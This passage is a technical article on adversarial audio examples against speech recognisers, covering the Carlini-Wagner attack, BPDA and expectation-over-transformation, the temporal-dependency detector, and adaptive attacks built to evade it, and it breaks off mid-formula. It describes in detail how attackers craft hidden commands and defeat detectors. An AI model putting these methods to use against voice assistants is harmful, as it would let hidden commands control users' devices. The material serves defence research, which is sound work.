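# Detecting and defending against audio adversarial examples: temporal-dependency checks, multiversion programming and defence GANs

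## What is an audio adversarial example, and what must a defence do?

An audio adversarial example is a recording with a small added signal, computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or attacker-chosen output while a human listener still hears the original. The model attacked is usually an automatic speech recognition (ASR) system, or recogniser, which turns speech into text in phones, cars and home assistants. Researchers write x for the original recording, δ for the added signal, or perturbation, and x + δ for the adversarial example. A targeted attack tries to produce one exact text, while an untargeted attack only tries to make the output wrong. Untargeted attacks worry people less because a few misspelled words are of little use to an attacker.

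In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018) describe how a targeted attack could alter a television advertisement too slightly for viewers to notice, yet make an Amazon Alexa speaker transcribe it as an order for 100 headphones. Earlier attacks on voice assistants used noise that people could hear but not understand, or ultrasound that they could not hear, whereas an adversarial example sounds like ordinary speech or music.

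The founding experiments date from 2018 to 2021, and most used three recognisers: DeepSpeech, a Baidu design that Mozilla released in an open-source version; Kaldi, an open-source toolkit popular in research; and Google's Lingvo. The success rates apply to those systems and would need to be measured again for a 2026 recogniser. The techniques are more general, since most need little more than a model through which gradients can be computed.

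### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that record the height of the sound wave at successive instants. These experiments usually use 16,000 samples a second, so a five-second clip holds 80,000 samples, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767.

Recognisers commonly begin by computing spectral features, which describe how strong each frequency is at each moment. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, describes the usual steps. The software cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, typically 20 milliseconds long, and uses a Fourier transform to compute the strength of every frequency in each frame. It then merges the frequencies into fewer bands spaced along the mel scale, a scale of pitch fitted to human hearing, so that the bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. Next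 it takes the logarithm of each band's strength, which imitates how the ear judges loudness. Many systems also apply a discrete cosine transform, which compresses the result by keeping the few components that hold most of the information. The resulting numbers are called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. These steps, which human experts designed and the network does not learn, discard much of the original waveform.

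The features go to a neural network. DeepSpeech uses a recurrent network, which processes the frames in order and carries memory from one to the next, so its output for each frame depends on the sounds around it. Fifty times a second, it produces a probability for each letter from a to z, for the space, and for a "blank" symbol.

A decoder turns these probabilities into text. The simplest method, greedy decoding, picks the most likely symbol in each frame, merges identical neighbours and then deletes the blanks. For example, with a dash for the blank, the frames "t t o – o o" become "too". Without the blank, all the o's would merge and the result would be "to". Beam search, which DeepSpeech normally uses, tracks several hundred candidate sequences at once and picks the best text at the end.

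Many frame sequences spell the same text, and the training data does not show which of them is right, because a transcript gives the words of a recording without the instant at which each letter starts. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss gets round the problem by counting all of them. Call a sequence π an alignment of the text p if merging and deleting turn π into p. Then

Pr(p | y) = Σ_π Π_i y_i(π_i)

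CTC loss = −log Pr(p | y)

where y_i(π_i) is the probability that the network gives to symbol π_i in frame i, and the sum runs over every alignment of p. Take a clip of two frames and an alphabet that has only the letter a and the blank. Suppose the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second. Three alignments spell "a": "a a" with probability 0.30, "a –" with 0.30 and "– a" with 0.20. They add up to 0.80, and the loss is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22. A loss of zero would mean that the network is certain of the text, and the loss grows without limit as the text becomes less likely.

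Anyone who has the model can compute this loss for any text, including text that nobody spoke. They can also compute its gradient, which is how quickly the loss rises or falls as each audio sample changes. An attacker can use an equivalent loss against recognisers that do not use CTC. Lingvo, for example, is an encoder-decoder network trained with cross-entropy loss, which works just as well for an attack.

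### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Training a recogniser means adjusting the weights of the network, step by step, to lower the loss on fixed recordings. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, did the reverse. They held the weights fixed and adjusted the recording. For a target text t, their attack on DeepSpeech solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), with the loudness of δ at or below a limit τ

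where ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared samples of the perturbation, ℓ is the CTC loss, and the constant c sets how much the target text counts against quietness. An optimiser computes the gradient back through the network and the spectral features to the raw samples, changes δ slightly, and repeats this up to 5,000 times. Once it has a solution, the attack lowers τ and carries on from there, until it can find nothing quieter.

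The obstacle had been computing the gradient through the feature step. In a paper from the same month, *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) still held that there was no efficient way to compute it, and designed an attack that did not need it.

Carlini and Wagner measure how loud a perturbation δ is relative to the recording x by comparing their peaks in decibels. The level of a signal, dB(·), is 20 · log₁₀ of its largest sample, and the relative loudness of the perturbation is dB(δ) − dB(x). If the perturbation peaks at 100 and the recording at 10,000, the perturbation's relative loudness is 40 − 80 = −40 dB. Each further drop of 20 dB makes the perturbation's peak ten times smaller.

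They tested the attack on 100 clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of recorded speech, with ten target texts for each clip. Every attempt succeeded, meaning that the transcript matched the target exactly. The mean perturbation was −31 dB, which puts its peak at about a thirty-fifth of the recording's. One example took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes each when the card processed ten at once. A refined loss function lowered the mean to −38 dB, but those examples reliably fool only a greedy decoder. The attack could also start from music, with a mean perturbation of −20 dB, and could erase speech from the transcript at less than −45 dB.

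Peak loudness is a rough guide to what people hear. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues played clips to listeners recruited online and asked whether they heard any background noise. For Carlini–Wagner examples 66% said yes, against 19% for clean audio. When Qin and colleagues shaped the perturbation so that louder sounds at nearby frequencies masked it, the figure dropped to 23%, too close to the clean-audio figure to establish a difference. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) had applied a similar idea to Kaldi, using the hearing thresholds from MP3 encoders. A perturbation can thus carry a fair amount of energy and stay inaudible, which is a reason for caution about any defence that relies on the perturbation being small in decibels.

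### Other attacks on speech systems

Four more attacks recur in the literature on defences.

Alzantot and colleagues attacked a small network that sorts one-second clips into commands such as "yes", "no" and "stop". Their genetic algorithm breeds noisy copies of a clip and keeps those that score best for a chosen wrong command. The network output that command in 87% of cases, although the attack changed only the eight least significant bits of each 16-bit sample.

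Taori and colleagues extended the genetic search to DeepSpeech and finished each attack using a rough estimate of the gradient. The attacks produced the exact two-word target in 35% of cases, and the transcriptions were on average 89.25% similar to the target.

*CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) hides spoken commands in songs. The attack worked on Kaldi in 100% of cases when the researchers fed the file in directly and in 96% when they played it through a loudspeaker.

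Qin and colleagues' robust attack on Lingvo produces perturbations that still work after simulated room echoes, but the researchers concede that the perturbations do not yet work when played in a real room.

### Measuring errors and alarms

Word error rate (WER) compares a transcript with a reference text. Count the words that one must substitute, delete and insert to turn one into the other, and divide by the number of words in the reference:

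WER = (S + D + I) / N

If the reference is "open the front door" and the recogniser returns "open a door", one of the four reference words has been substituted and one deleted, so the WER is 50%. Insertions can push it above 100%. Character error rate (CER) is the same calculation on characters. Some papers vary the formula. For example, *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) divides by the length of the longer of the two texts, which caps the rate at 100% and makes its figures hard to compare directly with others.

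The meaning of a word error rate (WER) depends on the reference text. Defenders measure it against what the speaker said, attackers measure it against the target text, and both want it to be low. On 1,000 clips, Qin and colleagues found that Lingvo got 58.6% of clean sentences entirely right, with a WER of 4.47%, but produced the attacker's sentence exactly in every adversarial case.

Detectors need a different measure. A detector usually gives each recording a score and raises an alarm above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean recordings. Plotting the share of attacks caught against the share of clean recordings flagged, for every possible threshold, gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial recording scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1.0 is perfect separation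 and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For example, if three adversarial recordings score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the adversarial recording scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The AUC does not determine which threshold to use, so whoever installs the detector has to choose one.

### Three kinds of defence

Detection flags a suspicious recording without changing it. The system can then refuse the command or ask the user to repeat it. An attacker who only wants to block service still partly succeeds, because the system does not act on the user's words.

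Purification tries to remove the perturbation and keep the speech by altering or rebuilding the recording before the recogniser processes it. Slightly damaging the perturbation is often enough to stop the recogniser from producing the attacker's sentence, but the resulting transcript may be nonsense rather than what the speaker said. Purification also runs on clean recordings, so any harm it does to ordinary speech affects all users, even when there is no attack.

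Adversarial training changes the model itself. The developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to give the right output on them. Training seeks the weights θ that minimise the expected value of max_δ ℓ(x + δ, y; θ), the loss on the correct output y under the worst perturbation δ within a set size. In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), which deals with software that identifies who is speaking, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues say that adversarial training takes considerably longer than ordinary training, needs careful tuning, and works poorly against attacks that were not used in training. Detection and purification leave the model unchanged, so a company can put them in front of a recogniser it already runs, which partly explains their appeal.

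### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has full access to the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit recordings and observe the output. A grey-box attacker knows some parts of the system but not others. Black-box attacks vary widely in how much information they need. The genetic attacks on spoken commands and on DeepSpeech count as black-box, but both require the model's numerical scores, and a commercial service may return only text. An attacker with even less information can build the adversarial example on their own model and hope that it also fools the victim. Researchers call this tendency of adversarial examples to fool other models transferability.

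An attacker may know every weight of the recogniser but not know that a detector protects it. Hussain and colleagues call this the "zero-knowledge" setting. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with the defence in mind.

A defence tends to look stronger than it is when tested against an attacker who does not know about it. The Carlini–Wagner attack shows why. It searches for the quietest perturbation that fools the undefended recogniser, without requiring that perturbation to be robust. The result only just works, and almost any disturbance moves the transcript away from the target. Carlini and Wagner found that they could destroy their examples by adding random noise too faint to upset the transcription of normal recordings. Faint noise would therefore work well against the original attack, but they were also able to optimise for perturbations that survived noise at −30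 dB. These were about 10 dB louder than the originals, and perturbations that survived MP3 compression were about 15 dB louder.

An adaptive attacker puts that requirement in. Suppose a detector passes the recording through some transformation g and raises an alarm if the transcript changes. Hussain and colleagues write the matching attack as

minimise c · ‖δ‖² + c₁ · ℓ(x + δ, t) + c₂ · ℓ(g(x + δ), t)

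subject to a limit on the largest sample of δ. The last term rewards perturbations that give the target text after the transformation as well as before it. An attack that built the defence into its loss in much the same way later defeated the temporal-dependency check, a detector that compares the transcript of a recording's first part with the matching part of the full transcript.

A defender has to show that no attack can succeed, whereas one working attack is enough to break a defence, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine image-recognition defences accepted at a single machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to resist white-box attackers, and broke six completely and one in part. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how to break thirteen more, even though their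 designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. The paper treats a test against an attacker unaware of the defence as only a sanity check. It also warns that an adaptive attack that does no better than an ordinary one is probably badly built.

The problem persists with newer models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) examines attacks that plant instructions in the material Google's Gemini models read. It finds that many academic evaluations still rely on non-adaptive attacks and so risk overstating how secure a defence is.

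### Attacking a defence that blocks the gradient

Some defences seem to stop even an informed attacker because they contain a step that passes no useful gradient. Rounding is the simplest example. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, tested a purification step that rounds every audio sample to the nearest multiple of a number q. If q is 256, samples of 1,000, 1,020 and 1,100 all become 1,024. Small changes to the input usually leave the output unchanged, so the gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps between multiples. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, multiplies the gradients of successive steps together, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. The attack then stalls because the optimiser has no direction to move in.

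Athalye and colleagues call this kind of effect an obfuscated gradient, and their answer to it is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In the forward pass the attacker keeps the rounding, so the recogniser transcribes the rounded audio and the loss is the true one. In the backward pass the attacker treats rounding as the identity function, whose gradient is 1, because a rounded sample is close to the original. In symbols, where f is the recogniser together with its loss and g is the rounding,

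∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

Suppose the resulting gradient indicates that the sample at 1,000 should rise, and each step of the optimiser adds 20. The rounded value stays at 1,024 for seven steps. On the eighth, the sample reaches 1,160, passes the midpoint at 1,152, and rounds to 1,280, which changes the recogniser's input in the direction the attacker wanted. No single step is exactly right, and the attack may need more steps than usual, but the errors largely average out over many steps. Using the approximation in both passes works far worse, or not at all, because the attacker would then be optimising as if the defence were absent.

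Carlini and Wagner had used this trick to get their examples through MP3 compression. It extends to any step that the attacker can approximate with a smooth function, including generative defences that rebuild the recording through a search with no usable gradient.

Athalye and colleagues advise suspecting obfuscated gradients if black-box attacks beat white-box ones, if one-step attacks beat many-step ones, if random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient methods miss, or if an attack allowed a perturbation of unlimited size still sometimes fails. An unlimited perturbation can replace the whole recording, so an attack that fails even then is broken, and its failure is not evidence that the defence works.

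Randomised defences call for a different technique. If the system adds fresh random noise to each recording, or picks its transformation by lot, a perturbation tuned to one draw will often fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) tunes it to the average instead:

minimise E_{r∼R} [ ℓ(r(x + δ), t) ]

where r is one random transformation and R is the distribution from which the defence draws it. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at every step the attacker samples one or more transformations, computes the gradient for each, and follows the mean. The averaging has to happen inside the loop. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* faults one evaluation for averaging several finished perturbations, each from an attack that had failed to begin with. Where a defence is both random and non-differentiable, an attacker can combine EOT with BPDA.

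The robust attack on Lingvo applies EOT to simulated rooms instead of a randomised defence. Qin and colleagues generated 1,000 random rooms for optimisation and another 100 for testing, each with its own dimensions and echo. In the test rooms, Carlini–Wagner examples never produced the target text. The robust examples produced it more than 60% of the time, and a version that the researchers also tried to make inaudible did so about half the time. Even in that version, 83% of listeners reported noise, compared with 6% for clean audio.

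## How does the temporal-dependency check work?

The temporal-dependency check has the recogniser transcribe the beginning of a recording on its own, and flags the recording if the result differs from the same part of the full transcript. Yang and colleagues proposed the check in 2018, after finding that an informed attacker could easily get round defences that alter the audio. It needs only the recogniser's transcripts, so it also works with a commercial service whose weights the defender cannot see. It requires extra computation because the recogniser has to process part of every recording twice.

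### The procedure

The defender picks a fraction k between 0 and 1, usually 1/2, and takes five steps for each recording:

1. Cut the audio at the fraction k of its duration and transcribe the first part alone. Call this text S_k.
2. Transcribe the whole recording.
3. Take the beginning of the full transcript, cut to the same length as S_k. Call this text S_whole,k.
4. Measure the distance between S_k and S_whole,k.
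5. Raise an alarm if the distance is above a threshold.

One of the paper's examples is a clean recording that DeepSpeech transcribes as "then good bye said the rats and they went home". It transcribes the first half of the audio as "then good bye said the raps". This has six words, so the check compares it with the first six words of the full transcript, "then good bye said the rats". One word of six differs, so the WER is 1/6, or about 17%. The cut probably fell close to the end of "rats" and left too little sound for the recogniser to distinguish a t from a p.

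The full transcript has ten words, and the first half of the audio produced six of them. Step 3 uses the length of S_k because people do not speak at an even pace. Keeping half the words of the full transcript would have left five, and the comparison would have counted an error the recogniser did not make.

One adversarial recording has the target text "this is an adversarial example". DeepSpeech returns exactly that for the whole recording, but returns "thes on adequate" for the first half. All three words differ from the first three of the full transcript, "this is an", so the WER is 3/3, or 100%. The paper's other two adversarial examples also have a WER of 100%. DeepSpeech transcribes the first half as "he is" when the target is "hey google", and as "he goes cancer" when the target is "hey google please cancel my medical appointment". Any threshold between 17% and 100% would separate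 these three recordings from the clean one.

Yang and colleagues also tried two other distances. Character error rate (CER) counts errors by character, so it treats "raps" for "rats" as one error in 27 characters, or about 4%. The longest common prefix is the number of characters before the two texts first differ. It is 25 for the clean recording and 2 for "thes on adequate", where only "th" matches. This measure is crude because one wrong letter near the start gives a low score even if everything after it matches.

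### Why an attack should fail the check

Yang and colleagues start from the observation that a recogniser is consistent on ordinary speech. Removing the second half of a sentence should barely change the transcript of the first half, because the sound that identifies a word lies mostly in and just around that word. They expect a perturbation to lack this consistency because the attacker computes it to push the output towards a target text, which doesn't require preserving the order of the original speech.

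The CTC loss sums over every alignment of the target text with the whole recording, so it doesn't fix where each letter falls. A four-second clip gives DeepSpeech 200 frames, while "this is an adversarial example" has only 30 characters. The letters could all fall in the last two seconds and the loss could be just as low. The attacker doesn't optimize the first half to produce "this is an", so there is no reason to expect that it will.

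The recogniser's design adds to the effect. The DeepSpeech model in these experiments is a bidirectional recurrent network, which processes the frames forwards and backwards, so its output at each instant depends on later sounds as well as earlier ones. By computing gradients through this network, the attacker's optimiser can use a change in the third second of a clip to help produce a letter in the first. Cutting the clip after two seconds removes that change. Ordinary speech loses its later context too, but the recogniser can usually transcribe it without that context.

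Clean transcripts are consistent because the recogniser has learned from many hours of speech to tie words to nearby sounds. The inconsistency of adversarial transcripts comes from one way of building an attack, so consistent adversarial examples could still exist. Hussain and colleagues cite later work that found the check ineffective, which is discussed in the next section.

The check may also work partly for a simpler reason. Carlini–Wagner examples are fragile, and cutting off the end of a recording may break them just as faint noise does. The failed transcripts fit this explanation. "He goes cancer" is not what the speaker said, but it resembles the target, "hey google please cancel", with the pieces in the right order. The perturbation in the first half still moved the transcript towards the target, but not far enough to produce it. If fragility is the reason, an attacker might beat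 the check by making a more robust example, without considering timing.

### The first results

For the main test, Yang and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on DeepSpeech. They took clips from Common Voice, which averaged 4.0 seconds, and from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, which averaged 4.3 seconds. The targets were the three phrases above. With k = 1/2, the AUC was as follows:

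| Collection | WER | CER | Longest common prefix | Trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 0.936 | 0.916 | 0.859 | 0.712 |
| LibriSpeech | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.806 | 0.645 |

The last column shows the results for a baseline. The researchers trained a small recurrent network, an LSTM (long short-term memory) with one layer of 64 units, to tell clean from adversarial audio directly. It did poorly, but it is a weak baseline because it was small and learned only from the recordings collected for this experiment.

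The check worked equally well on Common Voice and LibriSpeech, even though DeepSpeech with a language model had a WER of 27.5% on the clean Common Voice clips and about 3% on LibriSpeech. The check compares two transcripts from the same recogniser, so a word that it gets wrong in the same way both times does not affect the comparison.

Longer first parts worked somewhat better. On what appears to be the LibriSpeech set, the AUC by CER rose from 0.933 at k = 1/2 to 0.969 at k = 4/5, then fell slightly to 0.962 at k = 5/6. A likely reason is that the cut damages about one word however long the first part is. In a ten-word sentence spoken evenly, that is one word in five at k = 1/2 and one in eight at k = 4/5, so clean recordings look more consistent with a longer first part. More surprisingly, the check still detected adversarial recordings when the defender removed only the last sixth of the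 audio, which again suggests that the adversarial examples are fragile.

These figures come from few recordings. The paper mentions 50 files from each collection for its attack experiments, although its description of the set-up gives 100 for Common Voice. With 50 clean and 50 adversarial recordings, an AUC of 0.93 has a margin of error of about ±0.05 by the usual approximation. The gap between 0.930 and 0.936 is therefore too small to be meaningful, and the peak at k = 4/5 could be partly due to chance.

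Yang and colleagues also tested the check on CommanderSong, the attack that hides commands in music, using recordings supplied by its designers. All of them, apparently 25, gave inconsistent transcripts on Kaldi at k = 1/2, and the researchers counted each as detected. They do not report how many unaltered songs would have failed the same test. If any inconsistency counts as an attack, the check would also have flagged the clean sentence about the rats. The researchers left out one-second spoken commands, which are too short for the comparison to mean much.

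### Later tests on other recognisers

The fullest replication comes from Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, who used the check as a baseline for a detector of their own that reads the recogniser's output probabilities. They ran it on seven newer recognisers in four languages, with 100 clean and 100 adversarial clips for each, none longer than five seconds. Three of the recognisers use an LSTM. Two use wav2vec 2.0, a network that learns from untranscribed speech before it sees any transcripts, and two are transformers, which relate every part of the input to every other part. Pizarro and colleagues also repeated the comparison with background noise and room echo added to the harmless clips, which nobody had tried before. The results for the Carlini–Wagner attack were:

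| Recogniser | WER on clean speech | AUC, clean clips against attacks | AUC, noisy clips against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Italian | 15.7% | 0.856 | 0.824 |
| LSTM, English | 5.4% | 0.970 | 0.969 |
| LSTM, English, with language model | 4.2% | 0.910 | 0.885 |
| wav2vec 2.0, Mandarin | 4.4% | 0.994 | 0.982 |
| wav2vec 2.0, German | 8.7% | 0.984 | 0.956 |
| Transformer, Mandarin | 4.8% | 0.983 | 0.979 |
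| Transformer, English | 3.1% | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| Average | | 0.953 | 0.933 |

The average of 0.953 is slightly above the original result, so the finding was not specific to DeepSpeech. The check did best on the four recognisers without an LSTM, which suggests that it does not depend on recurrence. Transformers also use context from the whole recording, and an attack on them can likewise depend on distant sounds. A recogniser's low error rate did not guarantee that the check would work well on it. The check worked less well on the English LSTM with a language model than without one, even though the language model reduced the recogniser's errors.

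Against a psychoacoustic attack, which makes the perturbation harder for people to hear, the average was 0.959. The check does not depend on how loud the perturbation is. Noise lowered the average by only 0.02, though the drop was twice as much for the English transformer.

The check looks weaker once the defender has to choose a threshold. Pizarro and colleagues set a threshold for each recogniser using a separate set of recordings, aiming to flag at most 1% of harmless recordings while catching at least half of the attacks. Averaged over both targeted attacks and over clean and noisy speech, the check then classified 86.7% of recordings correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and flagged 3% of the harmless ones. On the Italian recogniser it caught 64 of 100 Carlini–Wagner examples and flagged 9 of 100 clean clips, nine times the intended maximum. The extra false alarms are not very surprising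 with short clips, because one misheard word at the cut changes the score a great deal.

Some published comparisons reuse the original results instead of replicating them. *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues, 2020) reports an AUC of 0.973 on Common Voice and 0.982 on LibriSpeech for a detector that looks for unusual activity inside the network. It takes the temporal-dependency check's scores, 0.936 and 0.930, from the original paper.

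### Attacks that the check tends to miss

The check depends on a mismatch between the target text and the transcript of the first part of the audio, so it does much worse against untargeted attacks, which have no target text. Pizarro and colleagues tested how well it distinguished three such attacks from clean speech. The average AUC was 0.743 for projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient away from the correct transcript while keeping the perturbation within a set size. It was 0.550, close to guessing, for a genetic attack, which changed few words (a WER between 18% and 44%) and so left little inconsistency to find.

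The third attack came from *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019). It removes the weakest frequencies in the speech, which people hardly notice but which causes recognisers to make mistakes. The paper tested the check on Google's speech service with 534 clean recordings and 266 altered ones, and found an AUC of only 0.527. Pizarro and colleagues later got 0.783 with a strong version of the same attack. Detection may be weak because the attack damages the sound fairly evenly throughout. The recogniser would then make the same mistakes on the first half alone as on the whole recording, so the two transcripts would agree.

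In the Google experiment, about 20% of the altered recordings produced no text, either for the whole recording or for its first part. If both transcripts are empty, they match perfectly, so the check would pass the recording as clean. The researchers removed these recordings before computing the AUC, and leaving them in would have made the check look even worse. Although an empty transcript is useless to someone trying to get a voice command through, it is ideal for someone who wants to keep a conversation from being transcribed.

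A targeted attack can also escape detection by changing very little. Akinwande and colleagues give the example of "Alexa, please call the doctor" turned into "Alexa, please call the doorman", where only the last word differs. With k = 1/2, the check never compares that word, so it will find nothing wrong as long as the perturbation does not change the earlier words. They did not run this attack, but the weakness follows from the procedure. The experiments on DeepSpeech used targets unrelated to the speech, which are easy for this kind of detector to catch. Moving the cut later helps only if the altered word then falls before it, and the attacker can choose to alter the final word.

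Few published tests cover the large speech recognisers now in commercial use. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) tried the check on services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI (Whisper large-v2). The paper's attack hides commands such as "open the door" in songs and needs no access to the target service. With k at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the attack still succeeded for all ten commands on all four services.

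The researchers had not designed the attack to evade this check, but the way they build the perturbation may explain the result. They place a synthetic voice speaking the command at a chosen point in the song, turn it down to the lowest volume at which four recognisers of their own still transcribe it, and then optimise. The perturbation therefore starts as quiet speech, with its words in order and each sound in its natural place, whereas a Carlini–Wagner perturbation starts without this structure. A recogniser that gets only part of the recording could be expected to transcribe the corresponding part of the command, as it would with a real speaker. The examples are also more robust than Carlini–Wagner ones, since they have to work on several recognisers at once.

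The test is less conclusive than its score of ten out of ten suggests. The paper counts a command as a success if at least one adversarial recording of it works, so the check may have caught many other recordings. The paper gives neither the threshold nor the share of unaltered recordings that the check would have flagged, so readers cannot compute an AUC for Whisper or compare the result with the 0.953 on the seven smaller recognisers. The command's position also matters, because if the command starts after the cut, the first part of the song may yield no words, and the original procedure treats an empty first part as matching anything.

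## Does the temporal-dependency check survive an attacker who knows about it?

An attacker who knows about the temporal-dependency check can defeat it while making the perturbation hardly any louder. In 2018, Yang and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on their own check, using 50 recordings from LibriSpeech and 50 from Common Voice, and reported that it resisted them. Two years later, another team achieved a 100% success rate with an attack that closely resembles the strongest of the three.

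### The segment and concatenation attacks

Yang and colleagues argue that the check is hard to attack, even for someone who knows where the defender cuts the recording, because the procedure is not differentiable. The distance between two transcripts is a count of changed words or letters, which has no useful gradient. Two of their attacks therefore try to make the transcripts agree without a loss term that compares them.

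The segment attack perturbs only the part of the recording before the cut. If that part alone could make the recogniser return the target text for the whole recording, removing the rest should change nothing. The attack succeeded on one recording in 50 (2%) in each collection.

The transcripts suggest that the segment attack failed because the second half of the recording still contained clear speech, which the recogniser went on transcribing. DeepSpeech transcribed one original recording as "and he leaned against the wa lost in reveriey". With the target "this is an adversarial example", the attacked recording came out as "this is an adversarial losin ver", where "losin ver" is left over from "lost in reverie", and its first half came out as "this is a agamsa". The attack would therefore probably have failed even without a detector. *FAAG* (2022), which describes a faster way to generate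 adversarial audio, found that perturbing part of a clip can be enough for a targeted attack if the attacker chooses the length of that part to suit the target phrase, the original audio and the recogniser's output. The segment attack instead takes its length from the defender's cut.

The concatenation attack perturbs the two parts separately and then joins them. In one version, the first part is made to transcribe as the beginning of the target text and the second as the rest. In the other, the first part is made to transcribe as the whole target and the second as silence. Neither version worked. One original recording describes how "a quantity of people" came one morning "and set to work in the loft". Transcribed separately, its two attacked halves gave "this is an" and "adversarial example", as intended. Once joined, they gave "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift".

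The concatenation attack probably fails because the attacker computes the perturbation for each half without the other half present, while DeepSpeech's output for every frame depends on both. Yang and colleagues treat this failure as evidence for the check. They add that joining separately processed parts barely affects ordinary speech, so it might be a useful way to detect attacks. However, the concatenation attack never optimises the transcript of the whole recording, so its failure is only weak evidence that the check would withstand an attack that does.

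### The combination attack

The third attack optimises both transcripts at once:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · ( ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ((x + δ)_k, t_k) )

where (x + δ)_k is the first part of the perturbed recording and t_k is the matching beginning of the target text. This removes the difficulty about differentiability. The attacker doesn't need the gradient of the distance between the two transcripts, because they already know what both transcripts should be and can use the CTC loss for each. If both losses get low enough, the transcripts agree and the distance is zero.

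Yang and colleagues varied the cuts that the attacker built into the loss and the cut that the defender used. These are the AUCs by word error rate (WER), apparently for LibriSpeech:

| Attacker's cuts | Defender cuts at 1/2 | Defender cuts at 2/3 | Defender cuts at 3/4 | Defender cuts at random, 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.957 | 0.943 | 0.889 |
| 2/3 | 0.932 | 0.611 | 0.956 | 0.879 |
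| 1/2, 2/3 | 0.633 | 0.536 | 0.942 | 0.801 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.653 | 0.633 | 0.785 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.701 | 0.684 | 0.681 | 0.742 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.736 | 0.723 | 0.715 | 0.734 |
| Random, 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.880 | 0.922 | 0.952 | 0.873 |

When the attacker and defender both cut the recording at 1/2, the AUC falls from 0.930 to 0.607. With character error rate (CER) as the measure, it falls to 0.518, which is almost the same as guessing. So the basic check, with a cut that the attacker knows, did not resist even its designers' own attack. Their claim that the check resists attack depends on the defender choosing the cut at random, between 0.2 and 0.8 of the recording.

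The random cut also becomes less effective as the attacker adds cuts. The AUC by WER drops from 0.889 against one cut to 0.785 against three and 0.734 against five. By CER it drops more slowly, from 0.882 to 0.801. With about 50 recordings of each kind, a score near 0.78 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.09, so the differences between neighbouring rows mean little, but the overall fall is probably real. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe the random version as apparently robust in all cases.

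Their summary gives the combination attack's results as 0.873 for LibriSpeech and 0.877 for Common Voice. Those figures are for an attacker who also picks the cut at random, which is far from the strongest attack in the table. They resemble the results for an attacker who guessed the wrong cut, which suggests that the attack drew one cut per recording and kept it. Expectation over transformation would draw a new cut at every optimisation step, training the perturbation to pass the check at all of them.

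The attacker's fixed cuts were also badly placed. The earliest is at 1/2, but half of the defender's random cuts fall before that point, where the loss has no term for consistency. The defender never cuts above 0.8, so it never uses the cut at 5/6. An attacker who spread the same number of cuts over the defender's range might have done considerably better.

Yang and colleagues report no score for the random cut against an ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack. A random cut sometimes keeps only the first fifth of a four-second clip, and if that part has two words, a single mistake gives even a clean recording a WER of 50%. The random version may therefore score below 0.930 even without an informed attacker, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop to 0.889 comes from the informed attack.

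### The 2020 re-evaluation

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry, describes attacks that break thirteen defences, including the temporal-dependency check, which is the only one that does not concern images. Carlini had earlier co-written the original attack on DeepSpeech.

Tramèr and colleagues thought the combination attack was nearly the right one, but its low success rate made them suspicious. The attack doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so any failure pointed to a fault in the attack itself.

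They had two guesses about the fault. One was that a single constant c weights both CTC losses, when the two might need separate weights. The other was a mistake in adapting the Carlini–Wagner code, which is hard to debug. That code lowers the loudness limit by 10% after each success, and an adaptation could easily get this step wrong, for example by lowering the limit as soon as the full transcript is right, before the first part also matches. They could not confirm either guess because Yang and colleagues had not released their attack code.

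The new attack minimises the sum of two losses:

L = ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ((x + δ)_k, t_pre)

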